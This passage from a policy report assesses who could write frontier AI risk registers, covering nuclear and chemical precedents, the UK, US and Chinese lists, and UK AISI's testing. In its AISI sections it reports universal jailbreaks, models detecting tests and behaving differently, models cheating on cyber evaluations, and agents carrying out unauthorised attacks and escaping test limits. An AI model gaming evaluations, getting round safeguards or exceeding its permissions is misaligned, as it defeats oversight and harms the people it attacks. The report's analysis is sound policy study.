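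Lewis's group reported in September 1978. It praised the fault-tree and event-tree method and said the study had made work on reactor safety more rational. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. There was often too little data, the team could not quantify common-cause failures, and some of its statistics were questionable. The team had also dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. Lewis's group found that in some cases the team had ignored or evaded good criticisms of the draft.

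In its policy statement of January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It still allowed staff to use parts of the study where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of the method. An internal survey had found that the study played a substantive role in only a few licensing decisions, so the withdrawal probably had less practical effect than the public statement suggested.

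On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, causing the kind of small leak that Rasmussen's team had warned about. The containment building held, as the team had predicted for severe core damage. But operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps that they needed, which the team's analysis of the Surry plant had not included. The two plants had different reactor designs, so the accident sequences were not directly comparable.

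Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's group, said in 2015 that the study had not missed any important accident sequences. That seems generous given the operators' mistake. Still, the accident supported the study's account of what could go wrong much better than it supported any of its numerical estimates.

Studying two plants and generalising to the rest also had limits. In November 1988 the NRC issued Generic Letter 88-20, which required each operator to examine its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Operators had the necessary drawings, maintenance records and staff, and they could fix what they found. The government had spent three years and $3 million on two plants, so doing the same for every plant in the country would have been a very large undertaking.

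### Did the move to industry weaken independence?

A company that assesses its own product has an interest in the result. In 1981 the American nuclear industry launched its own study of severe accidents, and by 1984 it had concluded that they were extremely unlikely and would probably release much less radioactive material than calculated in earlier studies. Bartel writes that the industry reached these conclusions "in an effort to prevent rulemaking". In Europe, the 46 chemicals that authorities judged unsafe were on sale even though REACH requires companies to ensure that their substances can be used safely.

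These are serious objections, but state authorship had not guaranteed independence either. The AEC kept the 1965 update from the public. Lewis thought the executive summary of the AEC's next study was really a public statement that reactors were safe. Some industry experts were more critical than the government, and reviews by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, broadly agreed with Lewis's. In this case, outside review did more to expose the problems than the choice of author did to prevent them.

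The NRC also kept the ability to do the analysis itself, so it could compare the operators' work with its own. In 1990 it published a new study of five plants, using over 15 years of additional data. The results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. European authorities still do some assessments themselves, but most chemical registrations have never had a compliance check. The shift to industry therefore probably reduced independence more in chemicals than in nuclear power.

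### What carries over to frontier AI

Under a rule like the 1993 regulation, officials would have to show that an AI model was dangerous before they could ask for tests, and without the tests they would rarely be able to show it. The REACH approach would make developers provide the evidence first, which goes further than a legal duty to report. An AI authority could also check the results more thoroughly than ECHA can. Companies have filed tens of thousands of chemical dossiers, but there are few frontier developers, so officials could read every submission. As with chemicals, they would have to watch for confusion over what had been tested, since a developer could test one version of a model and deploy another.

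REACH covers manufacture as well as sale, so a company can't avoid registration by using a substance only in its own factory. By contrast, an AI rule that applied only when a developer released a model to customers would miss internal deployment.

WASH-1400 suggests that a public author should put more effort into the paths to harm than into a single figure for total risk. But the fault-tree method would be hard to apply to AI, because it needs a defined set of parts and some idea of how often each one fails. Engineers can count how often a reactor's pumps and valves stick, but nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do. Some users also try to defeat the model's safeguards, and its failure rate, unlike a valve's, can rise when one of them publishes a working method that others can copy.

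Chemicals and reactors differ from frontier AI most in how long the product stays the same. The first published conclusions under the 1993 regulation appeared in 1999, five years after the first priority list. This was slow, but the findings were still useful because the substances had not changed. Reactors run for decades, which gave the NRC time to correct its early estimates. AI developers replace their models within months, so an authority that took five years over an assessment would describe a system that hardly anyone still used. Moving the work to developers would help only if they revised the analysis for each new version, whereas the 1993 regulation required companies to update their data at least every three years.

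## AI risk lists that governments have already written

Several governments have written lists of AI risks without full access to the models. Britain's has the form of a register, with a likelihood and an impact for each risk, but the government appears never to have published any of it. The United States and China have published lists that do little more than describe hazards and recommend precautions. The European Union attaches legal duties to its list of systemic risks.

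### Britain's AI Risk Register

In autumn 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up a team called the Central AI Risk Function to identify, assess and prepare for risks from AI. The team started the AI Risk Register the same year. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from ministers' written answers to questions in Parliament.

In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 6 February 2024, DSIT announced a "targeted consultation" that year to make sure the register captured the full range of risks. The register would be a "single source of truth on AI risks" for regulators, government departments and groups outside government. It would also help officials find risks that fell between regulators' remits. Nearly everyone who had answered the relevant questions in an earlier consultation wanted central government to do this kind of work, and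 some wanted it to build the risk team first.

Groups outside government could hardly use the register while it was unpublished, and an MP soon asked DSIT to publish it. On 19 February DSIT replied that it had committed to doing so and would begin a call for evidence on the listed risks from spring 2024. When next asked how many risks the register contained, DSIT gave no number, but repeated the commitment and said that publication would "commence from Spring 2024".

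A general election in July 2024 brought in a new government. In September, an MP asked whether ministers planned to introduce an AI risk register. Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that DSIT had introduced one in 2023 and that it helped the government track risks and reduce their likelihood and impact. In December, a member of the House of Lords asked about the register that the previous government had announced. Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks." Neither minister mentioned publishing the register or issuing a call for evidence.

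The next substantial detail came in February 2026, when an MP asked whether the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the AI Risk Register already included them. He said it covered the full spectrum of AI risks that could affect the UK, across national security, defence, the economy and society. The 2024 answers had not mentioned defence.

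By November 2026 no part of the register seemed to be public, and ministers have not explained why. The change of government may be enough to explain it, though a register that covers defence is also harder to publish than one about chatbots and consumer fraud. The register was intended as a reference work for everyone, but it seems to have become an internal tool for civil servants.

### Criteria and scores

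An MP also asked DSIT for its criteria for putting a risk on the register. Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, then a minister in the department, listed the factors that the team would look at:

- what models can do, who uses them and for what;
- how widely people have adopted them and how developers release them;
- other vulnerabilities;
- how far existing safeguards reduce the risk, and where gaps remain.

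These factors are sensible and correspond quite closely to the capability, exposure and safeguard fields that a frontier AI entry would need. But they aren't criteria, because the answer leaves out how likely or serious a risk must be before the team records it, and what evidence the team requires.

DSIT has said that the register gives the likelihood and impact of each risk, which would make it the only one of the three lists to contain risk estimates. DSIT has not published the scale. A government guide, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), gives some idea of how British officials score AI risks, but it is for departments' own AI projects, and the register may use another method. Teams using the toolkit score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Likelihood scores range from 1, for a probability below 5%, to 5, for a probability above 80%.

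That scale would work badly for the rare catastrophes that make people want a frontier AI register. A catastrophe with a 4% chance would score 1 × 5 = 5, but so would one with a one-in-a-million chance, and so would a trivial fault that was almost certain to occur. This is probably acceptable for a department installing a chatbot, and the toolkit allows teams to weight the scores. But a register of national risks would need to separate probabilities far below 5%. The toolkit acknowledges that AI lacks the historical data that people usually base such estimates on. It recommends combining expert judgement, tests of the model, trials and whatever records exist.

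The register may rest on better evidence than this suggests. In February 2024 DSIT expected AISI, which tests models before release, to supply "foundational insights" for the central risk assessment. The register could therefore draw on test results for unreleased models and contain capability statements that no public list has, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered a question in March 2026 about whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. He described AISI's work at some length and didn't mention the register. If it held the government's best estimates of frontier risk, his answer would have been an obvious place to mention it.

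### Who acts on the register, and who keeps it

A register is more useful if somebody has to respond to it. When an MP asked whether DSIT had a deadline for acting after it added a risk, Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave none, saying that the right response depended on the risk and that in many cases another department was the "risk owner". Dividing risks among departments is normal in government, where the health department plans for epidemics and the Home Office for terrorism, but it works less well for a risk that begins inside a model. A department can buy vaccines or protect a power station, but it can't retrain a company's model, so it may control only the last few steps before harm occurs.

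It is also unclear which department now runs the team. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and shared out its work. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The fact sheet did not mention the Central AI Risk Function. Seven weeks later, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* still described the function as a DSIT team that was preparing common risk scenarios and mapping their causes. This is weak evidence of which department runs the team now, because the guidance also gets the team's name wrong, calling it the "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team", and officials may have drafted the passage before the reorganisation.

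The Cabinet Office would be the natural place for a register. Its *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how to identify and report near misses. Both would produce evidence that a register could use, and the team would be close to AISI's testers. The government encourages departments to share their own logs of AI risks with the team, so it may already receive a steady supply of reports of small incidents from public services, though these would provide more evidence about badly chosen software than about frontier hazards.

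The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. A better register would not fill this gap, because officials can rate a hazard "likelihood 2, impact 5" without anyone having decided whether that risk is tolerable. The committee's evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants ministers to set the limits, with AISI supplying technical evidence. That seems right, since how much risk a country should accept is a political question.

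### The American list

In July 2024 NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. President Biden had ordered the profile in October 2023 and given the agency 270 days. NIST drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 people and released a draft for comment in April 2024. The profile took about nine months from the order, less than half the time Ofcom took from its call for evidence to its finished register.

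The final profile has 12 categories of risk, in alphabetical order:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities;
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias and homogenization;
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much;
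- information integrity, which includes disinformation;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with data or software from suppliers.

NIST then recommends about 200 actions, each linked to the risks it addresses. One is to have a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The draft had 13 risk categories and about 400 actions.

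NIST had asked for advice on how to sort the list. In *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommended categories that would make the list as easy to act on as possible, such as the stage of a system's life or the people involved. The final list stayed alphabetical, which is neutral but does not help a company with limited time decide where to begin.

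The profile doesn't assess named models or give the probability of any harm. NIST explained that risks were hard to estimate because outsiders could see little of the training data and the science of measuring AI was immature. It also listed only risks for which there was already some empirical evidence, leaving out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. The list therefore omits loss of control, which Britain's register includes. Requiring existing evidence has the same drawback as Ofcom's strict standard of evidence for its risk profiles.

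NIST said that future versions might add risks, but set no timetable. Politics also affects what a revision would contain. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework. The profile has categories on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. Similar cuts to the profile would reflect the current government's views rather than new evidence about the models, and a standards agency inside a government department has little power to refuse them.

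The profile is voluntary, but it has gained some legal value. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company accused of a violation may have a defence if it discovered the problem through its own internal review and otherwise substantially complied with the latest version of the profile, or with another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to follow the list. A federal agency could also change the effect of a state law by editing a document that it wrote as advice.

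### The Chinese list

TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. Version 2.0 followed a year later. China's national internet emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Research institutes and companies took part, so developers' knowledge could have influenced the text directly, although it contains no findings about particular models.

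Version 2.0 sorts risks by where they come from. Some are built into the technology, such as poisoned training data or a model whose decisions nobody can explain. Others arise when people use AI, and the framework divides these by whether they affect computer networks, the physical world or what people believe. A third group, new in version 2.0, covers wider consequences for society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI could escape human control. The framework matches the risks with technical precautions and recommendations for developers, service providers and users.

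The Chinese framework, like the NIST document, gives no probabilities, but it proposes a way to grade risks based on what people use a system for, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. A regulator could produce something like a risk estimate by applying this method to real systems and publishing the grades, but the framework only describes the method.

The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own, but TC260 can turn its recommendations into national standards, and the internet regulator can enforce rules on AI services. China has already put a narrower list into practice. In February 2024 TC260 issued security requirements for generative AI services that included 31 risks, most of them about what a chatbot might say, from undermining state power to infringing someone's privacy. Providers test their services against those risks as part of the assessment that regulators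 expect before a public launch. The list therefore had consequences quickly, but mainly for harms that an inspector can find by typing in questions and reading the replies. That method would not reveal much about a model's ability to carry out a cyber-attack.

China revised its framework faster than Ofcom revised its list, but could do so only because the framework contains so few claims that a new model could make false.

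### One hazard in both lists

Both published lists include help with biological weapons, grouped with other weapons of mass destruction. The two descriptions leave much of a full register entry blank.

| Field | NIST's profile (2024) | China's framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons |
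| Path to harm | A language model helps people without scientific training find and combine public information; specialised biological design tools may help create new agents | A model learns weapons theory from broad training data and can retrieve more; extremists or terrorists use it to design, make and use weapons |
| Models concerned | None named | None named |
| Capability evidence | Studies finding that language models gave little help beyond a search engine | None cited |
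| Safeguards | Actions for companies to take, with no record of how well they work | Precautions to take, with no record of how well they work |
| Likelihood | No figure, but language models at the time did not substantially raise the chance of an attack | No figure |
| Impact | No figure | A greater threat to world and regional peace, with no figure |

NIST's version is more useful for judging the risk because it discusses what stops people from making biological weapons today. If the main obstacle is finding information, a good chatbot removes it, but if it is laboratory skill and equipment, a chatbot that can explain all the theory may make less difference. NIST identified the facts needed to settle this question but did not settle it. The Chinese description goes straight from a model's knowledge to a terrorist's weapon and leaves out the steps at which most attempts would probably fail.

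The American entry has aged worse, however. Its reassuring judgement depends on studies of the language models available by early 2024. The judgement may have been fair when NIST published it, but developers have replaced those models several times since, and it could badly mislead a reader in late 2026. The Chinese entry made no claim about what current models could do, so newer models have not proved it wrong. Version 2.0 of the Chinese document also gives the hazard its own entry, whereas the first version listed it as one example of the misuse of technologies with both civilian and military uses.

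Neither list has much information on who might try to misuse AI. In October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Governments have more of this kind of information than developers do, so a government body would start with an advantage in this area, although the best evidence is usually secret.

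### What governments managed without privileged access

Governments can write broad hazard lists without privileged access to models, as American and Chinese officials have each done. Both lists cover weapons, cyber-attacks, bias, privacy and disinformation. They differ most on hazards that have not yet caused harm. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, reports continuing disputes across the field over what the risks are and how likely they are. More access to models would settle some of these disputes, but not whether a list should include harms that nobody has yet seen.

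Neither published list contains capability statements. NIST came closest with its sentence about language models and search engines, which summarised other people's research on unnamed models. Consultation could not supply the missing statements, because having thousands of members did not help NIST's working group examine unreleased models.

Risk estimates are missing partly because outsiders lack access, and NIST complained about how little they knew of training data. The science of measurement is also immature, which would limit even an author who had every document a developer owned. Britain's register suggests that officials are willing to assign likelihoods anyway, at least when nobody outside government will read them. Those scores might be good, but they have not had the kind of public challenge that led Ofcom to add terrorism to its entry on search boxes, or that exposed the overconfident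 figures in the American reactor study. Until someone independent examines the scores, it is hard to count them as evidence that a government can estimate frontier AI risk.

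## The UK AI Security Institute as author

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models itself, unlike those who wrote the American and Chinese lists. The British government set it up in November 2023 to examine powerful new models before release, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework" (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). AISI publishes test results rather than a register, but the results are detailed enough to show how much of a register it could write.

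### A research body without legal powers

AISI is part of a government department. It began in DSIT and moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Its original task was to gather evidence on the risks of advanced AI and develop technical tools for regulation, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It doesn't regulate anyone. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

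AISI therefore depends on voluntary agreements. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then its director, mentions memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Microsoft signed an agreement in May 2026. The companies benefit because AISI finds faults they can fix. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of vulnerabilities.

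Few other public bodies could meet the test of competence as well as AISI. Business Standard calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and AISI says it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with recruiting leading technical people into government at below private-sector salaries.

In February 2025 the UK government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and added a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, according to its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A register by AISI would probably be strongest on weapons, hacking, crime and loss of control, and weaker on intellectual property and discrimination, which are both on NIST's list.

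AISI's independence is harder to judge. It has published findings unfavourable to developers, including a September 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But no statute guarantees AISI's right to publish. The Prime Minister saw its most recent cyber results before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Such early access is normal for a government body, but it may also allow ministers to delay publication.

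Byrne (2026), the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away.

### How AISI tests models

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. The tests deal with cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society.

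The simplest tests are sets of questions or short hacking challenges, which software marks. AISI also asks models for longer pieces of work, such as step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two other AI models score these instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. AISI tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the scores. In its most demanding tests, AISI gives a model a goal and software tools, and lets it work through many steps alone.

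A model's test score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts' average, which works out at roughly 61%. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model is 60% better than a biologist, because most of a biologist's job involves work other than answering questions.

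AISI also measures how much a model helps people, which is closer to what a register needs. In one study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 0.25), the AI group's success rate would be about 54%. These results are for writing instructions, and a register entry on biological weapons would also need an estimate of how many people could carry them out.

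The main results show large improvements in a short time.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that would take a person an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified tasks related to a model copying itself | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below, 2022 | Up to 60% above |

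AISI would still need to make its definitions consistent. It describes an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience in its summary, but gives one to three years in its glossary. A reader comparing two editions of a register would need to know which definition applied.

AISI's specialists test safeguards by acting as attackers and looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They found one for every system they tested. Finding and applying an already public method took 10 minutes for one model, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. These times are useful for a register because they measure how much work a safeguard makes for an attacker. AISI warns that they don't measure risk directly, since a model may comply with a request but give an answer that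 is wrong or that a novice can't use.

AISI thinks its scores may be too low, partly because it often cannot retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

AISI did not name the models or the companies in the report because it wanted to show trends rather than rank developers. That is an obvious gap if AISI is to write a risk register. In 2026, however, it published evaluations of named models, and its cyber-attack tests are the best example.

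### The simulated network attacks

A short hacking challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many computers. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", for it to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with a planted 32-step route from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the route.

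In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model's results were still improving with more tokens at that limit, so an attacker who used more might have done better.

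Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes systems that control industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this was little evidence of whether the model could attack those systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones precisely. By the usual 95% standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. The first solution of Cooling Tower is probably better evidence of progress. The two versions had the same name, so a register must record exactly which version the testers used.

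Neither range had defenders watching for intruders. There were few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacks also started with the attacker already inside the network. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy. AISI staff worked on it for five months, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not plant an attack path in it. The models started with no passwords or hints and had to obtain a reusable credential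 for the research network's main administrator account.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168 and the median time as 15.4 hours. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

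The test still had no human defenders, and AISI turned off one important Windows security feature because it didn't work properly in the simulation. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, so the test again began from inside the network. AISI disclosed this and plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

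AISI has had other difficulties with its tests. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff have to check how a model reached an answer before they count it as a success. In another cyber exercise, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. These are serious problems, but they come from working with models that few other public bodies have the skill to test.

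### Filling in the cyber-attack entry

AISI's results can fill much of an entry on AI-assisted attacks against essential services. The cells below also use statements from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design of Zero Energy.

| Field | What the published evidence supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI-assisted intrusion into the systems that run essential services | Nothing |
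| Path to harm | Someone gives a model access to a network; the model explores it, steals credentials and takes control | How the attacker first gets in; how control of the computers leads to a loss of service |
| Models concerned | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, two versions of Claude Mythos Preview | Models that AISI has not received, including any that developers use only internally |
| Capability evidence | Every completed run on Zero Energy for the two Astra models; 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower for the newer Mythos Preview | Results against active defenders; how much the models help a human attacker |
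| Safeguards | Jailbreaks for every system tested by late 2025 | How well the cyber safeguards on the released models work |
| Exposure | Open-weight models a few months behind the leaders | Who uses the closed models for attacks; how well infrastructure operators defend themselves |
| Likelihood | An NCSC judgement that the newest models could "perhaps" compromise some company networks unaided | A probability, and a judgement specific to essential services |
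| Impact | Nothing | Hours of lost service, money and lives |
| Confidence | High for small networks that nobody is watching, low for defended ones | A record of where experts disagree |
| Date | April, May and December 2026 | Nothing |

The table shows how much a government author can do with access to the models, and it is much better than the American and Chinese lists.

AISI could also keep the entry reasonably current. It published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and about three months after GPT-6 Astra, far quicker than Ofcom managed with its register. Keeping the tests useful would be harder. Models solved Zero Energy as soon as AISI tested them on it, and TRT Haber reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. In May the leading models had already begun to exceed the limits of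 AISI's shorter cyber tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The gap on safeguards exists because AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, to find out what the models could do. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. A register should include both facts, because a criminal with a stolen or downloadable model faces no safeguards, while an ordinary customer does. AISI has the skills to test the public version too, but it would have to repeat the work whenever a developer changed a filter, which developers can do without announcing a new model.

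Actual misuse is a bigger problem. A developer can search its own records for customers who are trying to break into networks, but AISI sees only what the developer chooses to pass on. Other parts of government can help. The NCSC investigates attacks on British organisations, such as the one that forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline in late November, according to Cyprus Mail. But investigators may learn that an attacker used AI without being able to tell which model.

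AISI also sees only part of how developers use models internally. In July 2026 its staff described tests of the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own agents. This is unusually good access for an outside body, but a company could decline to give it. AISI cannot list models that a company has not disclosed, so the "models concerned" field would always be incomplete, and nobody outside the company would know how much was missing.

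Estimating likelihood also requires knowing how well real networks are defended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team.

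AISI knew what the models could do and the NCSC knew the state of Britain's networks, but neither could have made that judgement alone. AISI would therefore probably write a better register with a co-author. For biological weapons, it would need a partner that knew laboratories, and the people who might want to misuse them, as well as the NCSC knew Britain's networks.

### The interruption of access in 2026

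AISI began testing models before release in early 2024. That autumn, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. This pre-release testing arrangement came under strain in June 2026, when the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk that Britain would lose access to new models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

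On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners. AISI did not get to test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In a letter published that month, AISI said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold it back, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the United States and abroad.

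AISI continued to have access to OpenAI's models. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. By then the US government had set up its own pre-release reviews under the June executive order.

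The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. When Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed AISI's tests in October, he named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. AISI did receive GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November.

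British officials played down the episode, with some justification. AISI tested OpenAI's strongest models both before and after the interruption, and 17 days is short compared with the months AISI spends building a test. Developers also benefit from its work and had cooperated with it for more than two years.

A register depends more on consistent access than a research programme does. A research team that misses one model can write about the next, but a register that omits one may mislead readers who assume it covers everything important. Mythos 5.1 was also a bad model to miss, because Anthropic presented it as its most advanced for biology and cyber security, two of the subjects AISI works on most. The companies and the US government can each stop access, and AISI lost it in 2026 though Britain had done nothing to cause this.

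AISI's dependence on goodwill for access could also affect what it publishes. There is no evidence that it has softened a finding to protect that access, but readers could not tell if it had.

AISI could reduce the damage by recording which important models it had not tested and why. It could also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. In 2025 AISI found that the best of these were 6 to 10 months behind closed models, and in 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed. Two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In July AISI and the US testing centre, CAISI, jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, as they report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Even if every American company stopped cooperating, AISI could write capability statements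 about models several months behind the leaders. These would be useful to most organisations, which have more to fear from widely available models than from restricted ones, but they would give no early warning.

### Whether a statute would help

After the 2024 election, the new government promised an AI bill that would have made AISI an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Such bodies carry out public work at some distance from ministers. The bill has not become law. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd cited the same principle in October when a member of the Lords asked about binding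 regulatory functions, according to the same source.

Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, because the health regulator understands hospitals, but it works less well for hazards that arise before a model has any customers. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), came after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company.

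A statute would help most with AISI's independence and standing. Parliament could make AISI a separate body, require it to publish a register and oblige companies or public authorities to take account of it, much as section 98 and its related duties do for Ofcom. It could do this wherever the developers are based. At present the NCSC can advise organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, but organisations are free to ignore that advice.

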